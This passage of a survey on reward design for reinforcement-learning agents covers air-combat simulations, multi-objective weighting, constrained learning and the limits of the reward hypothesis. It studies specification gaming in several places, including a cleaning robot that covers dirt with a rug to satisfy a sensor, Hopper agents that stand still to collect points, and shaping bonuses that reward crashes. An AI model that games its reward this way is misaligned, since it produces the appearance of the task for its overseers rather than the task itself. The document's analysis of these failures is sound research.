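The theorem also doesn't protect an agent that is still learning. The potential is set to zero at the end of a run, so if it is negative elsewhere, ending the run gives a bonus, even if the run ends in a crash. If the aircraft crashes five steps short of its target, it gets 5 points for the crash, while a step towards the target gives about 1.04. The bonuses still add up to the same total over the whole run, so a fully trained agent gains nothing by crashing, but a half-trained one may respond only to the large bonus. On the lava grid with the wider view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava when no bonus was used, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Such crashes only waste time in a simulator, but they would be serious with a real aircraft.

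The theorem also applies when the original reward is wrong, so shaping preserves whatever policy is best under that reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small world where a robot should carry dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can also throw a rug over the dirt. Osei added a potential-based bonus for approaching the dirt and the bin, which helped the robot learn what the sensor rewarded. The trained robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count and delivered no dirt.

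### A distance bonus from air combat

The label "potential-based" does not always mean the exact formula. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained a drone to reach a target area while avoiding enemy drones. They describe part of its reward as potential-based shaping:

−λ(d_t − d_{t−1}),

where d_t is the distance to the target at step t and λ sets the size of the bonus. The natural potential here is Φ = −λd, for which the exact formula gives

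γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = λ(d_{t−1} − γd_t).

Fu and Yang's bonus, λ(d_{t−1} − d_t), leaves out the γ used in potential-based shaping. The two forms agree only if γ = 1, and Fu and Yang used 0.99. Even with γ = 1, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end of each run. Otherwise a drone that fails near the target collects more bonus than one that fails far away.

To show whether the missing γ matters, the table gives the discounted total of each of three bonuses for the aircraft that starts ten steps out, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The totals exclude the reward for arriving.

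| Route | Progress only, no charge for retreat | Plain change in distance | Exact potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| One lap, then straight in | 11.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Circling forever | 50.5 | 1.0 | 10 |

Fu and Yang's version, in the middle column, penalizes retreat, so the drone has no reason to circle. Their drone reached its target in 88% of test runs, so the bonus clearly did not stop it from learning. But the total depends on the route, and a detour loses 0.4 points. This adds a small incentive to hurry, beyond the one created by discounting the arrival reward. That might be welcome for a delivery, but in this mission it can work against the intended objective, since one behaviour Fu and Yang praise is the drone turning aside and waiting for two enemies to leave before flying on. Adding the γ, and a zero potential at the end, would remove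 this extra incentive with no drawback.

### Three rewards for the same fight

Toubman's thesis contains one of the few direct comparisons of sparse and shaped rewards in air combat. Two learning aircraft, a lead and a wingman each carrying four missiles, fought one scripted opponent. The pair won if they destroyed the opponent, and lost if it hit either of them or ten simulated minutes ran out. In the basic scenario, the opponent patrolled and attacked whatever it detected. In the others, it held its fire until close range, dodged incoming missiles, or switched between these tactics.

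The aircraft learned by dynamic scripting. Before each fight, an agent assembles a script from a stock of ready-made rules, and rules with a higher weight are more likely to get in. After the fight, a reward R between 0 and 1 changes the weights of the rules that contributed, by

max(100 × (R − 0.5), −25).

A reward of 1 adds 50 to a rule's weight, and a reward of 0 subtracts 25. Toubman capped the loss at 25 so that a good rule would survive an occasional undeserved defeat.

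Toubman compared three rewards:

- *Win-only*: R = 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.
- *Time and missiles*: if the pair fires m of its eight missiles and the fight lasts t minutes, a win earns R = 3/4 + 1/8 × (1 − m/7) + 1/8 × (1 − t/10), where the missile term cannot fall below zero. A loss earns R = 1/8 × m/8 + 1/8 × t/10. The best result is a quick win with one missile, and the worst is a quick defeat without a shot.
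- *Chance of success*: each missile that reaches its target earns its probability of destroying it, whether or not it would have done so on that occasion.

Under the chance-of-success reward, missiles do no damage during training, so the fight continues after one arrives. Each fight has 1 point available, and each missile that arrives earns its chance of success multiplied by what remains of that point. If the pair's first missile has a success chance of 0.1, it earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves 0.9. A second missile with a chance of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and leaves 0.18. Both aircraft receive the team's total of 0.82, which is the probability that at least one of the two missiles would have destroyed the target (1 − 0.9 × 0.2).

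In the opposite order, the missiles would earn 0.8 and 0.02, again 0.82 in total. The order matters only between the pair's missiles and the enemy's, which take their reward from the same point. If the enemy's 0.8 missile arrives first, the pair's 0.1 missile earns only 0.02.

Each combination of reward and scenario had 150 training runs. A run lasted 100 fights in the basic and close-range scenarios and 150 in the other two. That makes 75,000 fights for each reward and 225,000 for all three, though Toubman gives the total as 75,000. The table shows the average share of fights won at the end of training.

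| Scenario | Win-only | Time and missiles | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | .715 | .728 | .792 |
| Close range | .645 | .610 | .723 |
| Evasive | .571 | .574 | .683 |
| Mixed | .609 | .586 | .660 |
| Mean | .635 | .625 | .715 |

The chance-of-success reward performed significantly better than the other two. It beat the win-only reward by 8 percentage points, a relative improvement of 12.6%. The time-and-missiles reward was no better than the win-only reward, and agents trained with it took about 30 fights to level off, compared with 28 for win-only and 27 for chance of success.

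### Why the expert's terms did not help

Toubman blames the two added factors, time and missiles, and adds that other weights might have worked better. The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. The time-and-missiles reward was meant to make rewards less sparse by letting the agents learn from losses. But a loss earns at most 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25, and the weight rule turns every reward from 0 to 0.25 into the same change of −25, so a narrow defeat after ten minutes and eight missiles had the same effect on learning as an immediate one.

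Only the terms for winning had any effect, and these could favour the wrong tactic. Suppose one tactic wins 60% of its fights, each after nine minutes and seven missiles. A win earns 0.7625 and adds 26.25 to the weights, while a loss subtracts 25, so the average change per fight is 0.6 × 26.25 − 0.4 × 25 = 5.75. Another tactic wins half its fights, but in two minutes and with one missile. Its wins add about 46, so its average change is 10.4. Under the win-only reward, the first tactic has the larger average change, 20 compared with 12.5.

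A commander might well prefer wins that are quick and use few resources, and the agents may have learned to produce them. Toubman compared only win rates and how soon they levelled off, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents did. If the win rate is what counts, though, these terms changed the objective. They are not potential-based, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged.

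### Why removing luck did

Under the win-only reward, a poor shot that hits by luck adds as much weight as a perfect one, and it takes two defeats to cancel it. Bad luck can also turn the agent away from a good tactic. In the thesis, a missile always kills if it has flown 50 km or less, but the chance of a kill falls to 90% at 63 km and 10% at 71 km, so luck matters most for long shots. The chance-of-success reward replaces the result of each shot with its average, which removes the noise without changing how shots rank for an agent that maximises average reward. Repeating each fight many times with the same tactics and averaging the results is another option, but it takes far more computing.

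An earlier version of the experiment supports this explanation. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) used a simpler missile model, in which the chance of success fell steadily from 1 at launch to 0 at 80 km. The chance-of-success reward again beat the other two rewards in every scenario, by 10 to 19.4%. As in the thesis, its largest gain over the win-only reward came against the opponent that dodged missiles. Toubman and colleagues argue that lucky hits and unlucky misses matter most against such an opponent.

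Less noise may not account for the whole gain. Because the missiles were harmless, the agents could also learn from several shots per fight instead of stopping at the first hit. The two rewards also change a tactic's weights differently. If a tactic depends on one shot with success chance p, the win-only reward changes its weights by 75p − 25 on average, which is positive for any chance above one third. The chance-of-success reward changes them by 100p − 50 (for p above 0.25), which is positive only above one half. A tactic with a 40% shot therefore gained 5 points on average under the win-only reward and lost 10 under the other. The agents may have improved partly because tactics that relied on mediocre shots no longer gained weight. Running the win-only reward with a penalty of 50 for losing would have helped to separate this effect from that of less noise.

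The method also depends on a number that only a simulator can supply. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that a real missile's chance of success depends on much more than the distance it has flown, and they leave open whether the advantage would persist with noisier data.

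## Combining several objectives with weights, priorities and limits

Toubman's time-and-missiles reward merged winning, speed and ammunition into one number before training began. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps such goals separate. After each step the agent receives a vector, a list with one number per objective, and its return is also a vector. Someone still has to decide which of two vectors is better. Most designers do this with fixed weights, which can never select some sensible options.

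### Three plans

Suppose a commander has three plans, each with a score from 0 to 10 for the mission and for the survival of the force.

| Plan | Mission | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Plan A takes the objective but loses the whole force, Plan B keeps everyone safe but achieves nothing, and Plan C achieves a little under half of the objective and keeps a little under half of the force safe.

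An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three plans pass this test. Plan A does better than C on the mission but worse on survival, and B does the reverse. A plan with scores (3, 4) would fail, because C is better on the mission and equal on survival. The test rules out such plans, but it doesn't choose among those that remain.

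To choose, the designer can turn each vector into a single number, which researchers call *scalarisation*. The usual method is a weighted sum. If the mission has weight w and survival has weight 1 − w, the plans score

A: 10w
B: 10(1 − w)
C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Plan A scores at least 5 if w is one half or more, and plan B scores more than 5 if w is less than one half. Plan C, the compromise, scores 4 whatever the weights are, so adjusting the weight will never select it. The choice also jumps between extremes, since the force stays at home when w = 0.49 and destroys itself when w = 0.51.

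A rule with a limit does select C. If the commander requires a survival score of at least 3 and then chooses the highest mission score, A is ruled out and C beats B by 4 to 0.

Weights fail here because C is a rather poor compromise. On a graph with mission on one axis and survival on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it. Weighted sums select only options on the outer edge of the plotted options, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls the *convex hull*. If C had scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. But combat may well produce options like (4, 4), since half a force sent on half a mission can achieve less than half of either goal.

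### Average results and single runs

Suppose the commander tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The average result is (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. But each run ends at either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so no single run is balanced.

Whether the coin toss is better than C depends on what the commander values. A *utility function* u gives every vector a value, and it need not be a weighted sum. Suppose that a result is only as good as its worse score, so that u = min(mission, survival). There are two ways to value the coin toss:

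- *Scalarised expected returns*: average the results, then apply u. This gives min(5, 5) = 5.
- *Expected scalarised returns*: apply u to each run, then average. This gives ½ × min(10, 0) + ½ × min(0, 10) = 0.

Plan C is worth 4 whether we score the average results or score each run and then average the scores. The coin toss is worth more than 4 by the first calculation and less by the second. Under a weighted sum the two calculations always agree, so a designer who uses weights may never notice that other scoring rules require a choice between them.

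Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter can plan for a good average. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. A simulated opponent that flies hundreds of training sessions is like the commuter with the flexible employer, and a mixture of reckless and cautious flights might even be useful to students. A force that fights a battle only once can't rely on the average, because it will get one of the two extreme results.

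A limit is also incomplete until the designer decides whether it applies to the average or to each run. A commander who follows A in 70% of runs and B in 30% gets (7, 3) on average. This average meets the requirement of at least 3 for survival and beats C on the mission, but the commander loses the whole force in 70% of runs.

### Objections to tuning weights by trial

Designers usually assign points to events, train the agent, watch it, and change the points until the behaviour looks acceptable. Lockheed Martin's team did this with playbacks of PHANG-MAN. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this method.

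One problem with tuning weights by trial and error is that the designer tries a few sets and stops at an acceptable policy, which may be far worse than one that nobody tried. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A team trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared several utility functions, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

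They also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to someone else. A designer who picks weights is guessing both what the decision-maker prefers and how the weights will change the behaviour. Doubling the weight on an objective does not double the result, as the jump from B to A shows.

The weights in a reward can determine when an agent shoots, as an example from the simulation company Soar Technology (SoarTech) shows. In *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents*, Lebanoff, Paul and colleagues placed a simulated soldier among 50 enemy and 50 friendly figures. The soldier gets 1 point for shooting an enemy and loses 4 for shooting a friend, 2 for hitting nothing and 10 for walking into a wall. The penalty for walking into a wall is therefore two and a half times the penalty for shooting a friend. If the soldier could not tell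 friend from enemy for certain, the reward would favour firing whenever the chance p of an enemy satisfied p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means above 80%. The 4-point penalty thus leads to a rule of engagement, but the paper gives no reason for choosing that value.

The third objection is that a single score makes an agent's choices hard to explain. If someone asks why a robot broke a vase, its designers can say only that swerving would have lowered the score by, say, 3.451 points. With separate scores, they could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. They could then debate whether the estimate or the priority was wrong. Lebanoff and colleagues compare five kinds of agent by total score, but a total of 20 can come from 20 enemies and no friends, or from 40 enemies and five friends.

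The fourth objection is that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences, such as a preference for plan C or for fairness between several people. Finally, preferences change over time, and an agent with fixed weights then needs retraining.

Despite these objections, weighted sums are simple and often work. They turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, so the standard algorithms and their convergence proofs apply. Hayes and colleagues accept that a weighted sum is the right choice when the objectives have market prices. PHANG-MAN and most of the other combat agents described above learned from weighted sums. Two of the objections concern how designers use weighted sums more than the mathematics. A designer can record each term separately, as BVR Sim allows, and can let a commander choose the weights. A more systematic search for weights would address much of the complaint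 about blind tuning, and designers can retrain an agent when preferences change, though this is slow. The only objection that better tuning cannot answer concerns preferences that no weighted sum can represent. It matters when the compromise people want lies below the line between the extremes.

### Ordered priorities

Instead of weighting the objectives, a designer can rank them. This is called a *lexicographic* ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words. The agent maximises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. A strict order is too crude for the three plans, because it selects B if survival ranks first and A if the mission does.

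A threshold fixes this. Survival counts only up to 3, so B and C tie at 3, A has 0, and the agent chooses between B and C by their mission scores. Any threshold above 0 and up to 4 gives the same answer, so the commander needs only a rough idea of the right number. A threshold above 4 selects B. Some methods instead use *slack*, the amount of the top objective that the agent may give up to improve the next one. The best survival score here is 10, so a slack of 7 has the same effect as a threshold of 3.

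Thresholds can also produce choices that few commanders would want. A plan with scores (10, 2.9) would lose to C because of a tenth of a point.

They are also hard to learn. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. They say this is because the Bellman equation, which is behind the Q-learning update in the first section, does not apply. The equation treats the value of a state as the next reward plus the value of the state that follows, but with a threshold, the best action can also depend on the past. A force that has already secured its 3 points of survival should press on with the mission, while another in the same position without those points should be careful.

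Some forms of ordering have algorithms with convergence proofs. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) recommend ordered subtasks over engineering a single reward, but they call problems with ordered subtasks "notoriously difficult to solve" when states and actions are continuous, as they are in flight.

### Limits and the multiplier

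Constrained reinforcement learning states a limit directly: maximise the average mission score M, provided that the average survival score S is at least 3. The usual method adds the limit to the score with a multiplier λ (lambda), so that the agent maximises

M + λ(S − 3).

The algorithm adjusts λ during training. When survival is too low it raises λ, and when survival is higher than necessary it lowers λ, though never below zero:

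λ ← λ + η(3 − S),

where η is a small step size. The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm finds the weight.

For the three plans, the score to maximise is 10 − 3λ for A, 7λ for B and 4 + λ for C. A scores highest when λ is below 1, and B when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 they tie at 7, while C scores only 5. So the agent learns A at first, with a survival score of 0, and λ rises by 3η per round. Once λ passes 1, the agent switches to B, with a survival score of 10, and λ falls by 7η per round. In the long run it uses A about seven times for every three times it uses B, and the average of (7, 3) meets the limit exactly. The agent never uses C, because the multiplier is just a weight that adjusts itself, and no weight makes C score highest.

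The designer can avoid this by limiting how often something bad happens instead of how bad things are on average. Let the cost of a run be 1 if survival ends below 3 and 0 otherwise, and allow at most 5% of runs to have that cost. Apart from a constant, the plans now score 10 − λ, 0 and 4, so C scores highest when λ exceeds 6. The agent ends up using C in about 95% of runs and A in the rest. The 5% limit is still a value judgement, but a commander can read and dispute it. Selmonaj and colleagues could have limited friendly fire in this way instead of letting the accepted amount depend on the win rate.

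*Indicator* costs record only whether something happened. In the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) builds a framework on these costs and presents it as a more direct way to specify behaviour than adjusting rewards. Roy also concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

### Priorities written as logic

Designers can also keep a single score but replace the sum with something that punishes imbalance. In Fulfillment Priority Logic, from El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, each objective has a score between 0 and 1, and the designer joins the objectives with operators such as "and". The "and" of n scores is a power mean,

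((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), with p at or below zero.

At p = 1 this formula would be the ordinary average. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, and as p falls further it approaches the minimum. On this scale the plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The ordinary average gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, while the geometric mean gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so "mission and survival" selects plan C.

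The formula also guarantees a minimum. With two objectives and p = −2, a combined score of 0.9 means that neither objective is below 0.82. (The paper gives 0.38, but by its own formula that figure belongs to a combined score of 0.5.)

El Mabsout and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a one-legged robot that must hop forward in the Hopper task. The standard Hopper reward gives 1 point per step for staying upright, plus the robot's speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Agents trained on it often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. Under the logical version, which required speed *and* low effort, standing still scored 0.00004. After 48,000 training steps, agents trained with the logical version averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward over ten runs, compared with 750 for the same algorithm without it. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their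 algorithm learns quickly but ends up with lower final performance.

A designer who uses the logic still has to choose numbers. The designer can give one objective priority by adding an offset to the others, which makes failing at them less serious. If survival has priority, the logic still selects C with an offset of 0.1 on the mission, but selects B with an offset of 0.5. The method also combines average future scores, not the results of single runs, so it would rate the coin toss between A and B at 0.5, above C.

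### Why the agent must keep score after training

An agent that evaluates each run by its total rewards has to know what it has earned so far in that run. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows this with a two-step example. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals.

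If the agent remembers what it got, it picks the opposite and always ends at (4, 4), worth 4. If it sees only its current situation, which looks the same in both cases, it chooses wrongly half the time and ends at (8, 0) or (0, 8), worth 0, so its average is 2. The usual fix is to add the rewards collected so far to the agent's description of its situation.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with a non-linear utility function generally needs rewards for as long as it operates, even if it has stopped learning. Earlier work had missed this. An ordinary agent needs no rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the situation. The same can be true of an agent with a non-linear utility function, for example when nothing in the environment is random or when all rewards come at the end.

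This is a small problem for computer-generated forces, since the simulator can keep calculating the scores, but it is harder for physical machines. Researchers who train robots often measure the reward with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that will not be available after training. A real drone that had to balance damage to the target against its own risk would need to measure that damage during the mission.

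Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but they warn against adding the model only after the agent has been trained. In their example, the model would predict the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) for the first step, which is (2, 2). The agent never actually receives (2, 2), and the prediction doesn't help it choose its next action, so it again averages 2. If the agent also had a safe option that always ended at (3, 3), training with the predicted rewards would teach it to take that option and get 3 every time.

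### Leaving the choice to the commander

If nobody knows the right trade-off in advance, the agent can learn several policies, and a person can choose among them after training. Hayes and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. *Outer-loop* methods repeat ordinary training with different weights or other settings. *Inner-loop* methods change the algorithm so that it stores several vectors for each action and discards any that another vector beats, leaving the Pareto-optimal ones. Around 2021, most inner-loop Q-learning methods still worked only with tables, which are far too small for realistic combat.

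A commander can choose only from the plans the method has found, and repeating the training with every possible weight finds A and B but never C. Missing C does no harm if average results count and the commander is willing to mix plans, but it matters in a single battle. The number of objectives can also become unmanageable. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about seventeen for the purchase of a tank.

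The best-measured military attempt uses weights. Källström and Heintz, in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a strike aircraft and an escort to approach a target with air defences. The escort carries a jammer, which works best when the two aircraft fly in formation and line up with the target. At each step the reward was

r = θ × time + (1 − θ) × safety + progress towards the target.

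The time term is −1 per second. The safety term penalizes distance from the formation and rewards good alignment. Before every practice flight, the software drew a new θ between 0.2 and 0.8 and included it in the agents' observations, so a single set of policies learned to respond to the whole range. An instructor can change θ without retraining the agents.

The table shows the average scores over 1,000 test simulations. Higher, meaning less negative, is better.

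| θ | Safety | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −358.1 | −396.4 |
| 0.5 | −399.5 | −349.6 |
| 0.8 | −485.1 | −339.0 |

Turning the dial changes behaviour in the intended direction. In one example flight, the cautious pair lined up before entering the range of the air defences and took 179 seconds, while the fast pair entered before it had lined up and took 141. The separate scores also show a trade-off that a single total would hide. Raising the dial from 0.2 to 0.5 gains 47 points for time and loses 41 for safety, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 gains only 11 more for time and loses another 86 for safety.

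The policy for 0.8 may not be the best one under its own weights. Without the progress term, it scores 0.8 × (−339.0) + 0.2 × (−485.1) = −368, while the policy for 0.5 would score −360 with the same weights. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but if it is real, training did not find the best policy for those weights.

"Safety" here means formation and alignment. The results do not report how often the air defences detected or hit an aircraft, so they can't show how much risk the cautious setting avoids. Källström and Heintz also left tests with human pilots in simulators to future work.

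The German Army and Airbus let the operator state priorities in words. In ReLeGSim, the ground-battle simulation of Möbius and colleagues, the neural network receives the current objective as a short text, along with the map and the state of each company. An operator could first order the companies to move hidden to an area and then, on contact with the enemy, to destroy all enemy forces. Each priority has its own reward, and when several apply at once, the software adds their weighted rewards. Training starts with one fixed objective and some extra rewards to help the network learn, and later draws objectives at random. Training a model takes a billion simulation steps, or seven days on one server with two graphics cards.

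Möbius and colleagues compared the win rates of an agent trained with one priority and an agent trained with three. The agent with three learned more slowly at first but later did better, which they attribute to more varied exploration. Win rate does not measure obedience, since an agent that ignored its orders could win just as often. To illustrate the orders to attack as fast as possible or to lose as few units as possible, the paper gives two screenshots in which the companies move differently, but no figures for how much faster the fast attack was or how many units the careful one saved. Designers also still have to write rewards when orders are given in words, because an operator who asks for few losses gets whatever reward the designers attached to that phrase.

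SoarTech tried an order of priorities that users can change. *Hierarchical, Discontinuous Agent Reinforcement Learning Rewards in Complex Military-Oriented Environments* (Newton, Ballinger and colleagues, 2022) describes agents with separate rewards for separate goals, which the agents can rank and re-rank in a hierarchy. The purpose was to produce many different opponents quickly, including some with conflicting goals. The abstract gives no measurements of how well the agents fight or whether they behave as intended after the order changes.

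### Alignment as a multi-objective problem

Peter Vamplew and colleagues have applied the same reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions. Hayes and colleagues, who include Vamplew, summarise the argument. People want a system to do its task, but also to be safe, fair, lawful and explainable. These additional demands can conflict with the main reward, so it makes sense to represent them as separate objectives. For example, an agent that accounts for risk already has to combine its expected reward with some measure of danger.

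*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* gives the example of an agent with two objectives, to make money and to avoid harming its surroundings. Under a weighted sum, enough money makes up for any amount of harm. A threshold on harm prevents money from making up for harm beyond that threshold.

Separate objectives help only with values that somebody has listed and can measure. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller that treats pollution in part of a city as one objective. When people look at a map of the results, they see that pollution is high around a school and add a second objective for sensitive places. Keeping pollution separate from travel time made the problem easier to find, but people still had to notice it on the map because none of the original objectives dealt specifically with the school.

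## Whether a single number can express every goal

Standard reinforcement learning gives the agent a single number, called the reward, at each step. Many researchers believe the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, credits it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who stated it in 2004.

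A suitable reward may exist without anyone being able to find it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward always exists if the task is to follow one particular policy. For example, the designer can give 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But a designer who could write this reward would already know what the aircraft should do in every situation, and would have no reason to train an agent.

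Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies as the designer would. Training on a hard problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences a reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. Under their reading of the hypothesis, a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, but a sensible person could have preferences that violate any of the five.

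- *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. A commander can usually do this for two refuelling stops, but may be unable to rank the loss of a hospital against the loss of a platoon. This need not be a tie, because a tie would break if the platoon lost one soldier fewer, and the commander may still be unable to choose.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers attack to siege and siege to retreat also prefers attack to retreat. But suppose three plans take 60, 50 and 40 minutes, with loss risks of 2, 3 and 4%. A commander who thinks one percentage point is too small to estimate will prefer 50 minutes to 60 and 40 to 50. The same commander may still prefer 60 to 40, because two points is a real difference.
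- *Independence.* A pilot who prefers the northern route still prefers it if fog may cancel the flight. But suppose a commander accepts losing the aircraft in at most 5% of runs. A bold plan succeeds in 90% of runs and loses the aircraft in 8%, while a careful plan succeeds in 60% and loses it in 4%, so the commander chooses the careful plan. If there is an even chance that fog cancels the flight, the bold plan's figures fall to 45% and 4% and the careful plan's to 30% and 2%. The commander now prefers the bold plan.
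- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Most commanders would risk a drone for better photographs if the risk were small enough. A commander who accepts no chance at all of firing on a hospital, however much faster the victory, breaks this condition.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse the preference. A pilot who would rather land at one base than another usually feels the same however the flight began. But a pilot who varies the route to avoid ambushes prefers south after flying north, and north after flying south.

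The first four conditions guarantee a function u that gives every history a value, so that better prospects have higher average values. The fifth turns these values into rewards. For a first step t and two possible futures A and B, it implies that

u(t, then A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t, then B) + γ(t)u(A).

If B is an empty future with value 0, this becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A).

So the value of the whole history is a reward for the first step, u(t), plus the discounted value of the rest. The discount γ(t) may differ from step to step, but the combat agents described above use a fixed one.

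Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people break the rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how the person behaves in pursuing them. This is a fair answer where people make mistakes, but the commander with the 5% limit may have thought carefully about that limit. A better objection to that commander is that once the fog clears, the bold flight has an 8% chance of losing the aircraft, a risk the same commander would have refused if there had been no fog. The commander has to decide whether the limit applies before or after the weather report.

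Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the reward when the conditions hold. It sorts short histories from worst to best and then, for each one, finds the gamble between the best and worst histories that is equally good. With 1,000 possible observations and ten actions, there are about 20,000 histories. Sorting them takes more than 250,000 comparisons, which is more than any commander could make, let alone make consistently.

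### Two bases and two routes

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a very small example of a goal that an ordinary reward cannot express. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, such as the present state and action, and not on what happened earlier. They asked whether such a reward can separate a set of acceptable policies from all the others.

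In their example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. Suppose an aircraft flies back and forth between two bases and can take a northern or a southern route each time. The state records only which base it is leaving. To avoid ambushes, it should go out by one route and return by the other. Let n₁ and s₁ be the rewards for flying north or south from the first base, and n₂ and s₂ the rewards from the second. Every round trip is the same under a fixed policy, so it is enough to compare one:

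- out north, back south: n₁ + γs₂
- out south, back north: s₁ + γn₂
- north both ways: n₁ + γn₂
- south both ways: s₁ + γs₂

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to n₁ + s₁ + γ(n₂ + s₂), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are. If the acceptable policies tie for the best score, all four policies tie.

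The designer can solve this problem by recording the last route in the state and giving 1 point whenever the new route is different. The reward function can also have its own small memory, in which case researchers call it a *reward machine*. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar two-state example of a goal that reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot.

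Another solution is to keep two scores. One counts northern flights and the other southern flights, with the return flight discounted by γ, and a policy is acceptable if both scores are at least γ per round trip. Flying north both ways gives a southern score of 0, so it fails. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), every set of deterministic policies has a set of Markov rewards that can pick it out.

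Goals of this kind are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Such sets became more common as the policies in them became less alike.

They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a matching reward or determines that none exists. It needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. With four states and three actions there are only 81 policies to judge, but with twenty states there are about 3.5 billion. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

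### Three military instructions

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that designers want to set: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could do. They found that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of each kind, though memory helps with some of them.

The instruction "balance the mission against survival" could mean raising whichever of the two average scores is lower. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies by several average scores only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum of those scores. Ranking policies by their lower score doesn't meet this condition unless one of the scores is never higher than the other.

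Memory helps if each run has to be balanced, but not if only the averages do. To balance each run, the designer can add the running totals to the state and give the smaller total as the reward at the end. On average, the previous section's coin toss between plans A and B is better balanced than either plan. But under any single reward, even with memory, the toss is worth the average of the two plans, so it can't score higher than both.

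The goal **"lose the aircraft in at most 5% of runs"** applies to the whole set of runs, so recording what has happened so far in a run doesn't help. With the bold and careful plans above, the best permitted policy uses the bold plan in a quarter of runs and the careful one in the rest. It loses the aircraft in exactly 5% of runs and succeeds in 67.5%. A single reward can make this mixture optimal only if both plans score the same, which happens when the penalty for losing an aircraft is 7.5 times the reward for a success. The bold plan alone then scores just as well, even though it loses the aircraft in 8% of runs. Constrained learning, described in the previous section, can impose the limit directly.

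The commander could reword the instruction as "lose no more than five aircraft in a campaign of 100 flights". The designer can then treat the campaign as one long run and add a count of losses to the state.

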